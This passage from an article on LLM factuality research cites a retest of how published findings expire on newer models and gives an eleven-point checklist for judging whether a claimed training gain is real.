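Results on an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to current assistants. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 newer models. They classed 44% as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. For example, 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fabricated in 2023, but the newer models they tested rarely invented any. Most of the expired findings describe failures rather than training methods, but a method that fixes an error is of little use once models no longer make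 that error.

### A checklist for judging a claimed gain

A reader can often answer the early questions in this list from a paper's tables, but the later ones require reading the model's answers or running new experiments. Sun's seven-point checklist covers data overlap, judges, simple baselines, length, refusals and chance, but not relevance or the source of evidence.

1. How many answers were correct, wrong and abstained? If correct answers didn't increase, the gain is caution.
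2. How many supported and unsupported claims does an average answer contain, and what score does an answer with no claims get?
3. Did the trained and untrained models answer the same questions, with the same judge, search tool, test version and target $K$?
4. Did any test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data?
5. Is the gain larger than the variation between repeated scoring runs and between at least three training runs? A confidence interval should compare the two models question by question.
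6. Does the method beat a cheap alternative, such as asking the untrained model to reason first?
7. Which stage of training produced the gain, and did the reward actually rise during that stage?
8. Does the gain remain after removing irrelevant claims? Someone should check a sample of the removed claims by hand.
9. Does it remain with a second judge and a second source of evidence?
10. What do the highest-scoring answers look like? Reading twenty of them can reveal padding that an average hides.
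11. Has anyone outside the original team repeated the result at full scale, and on a current model?
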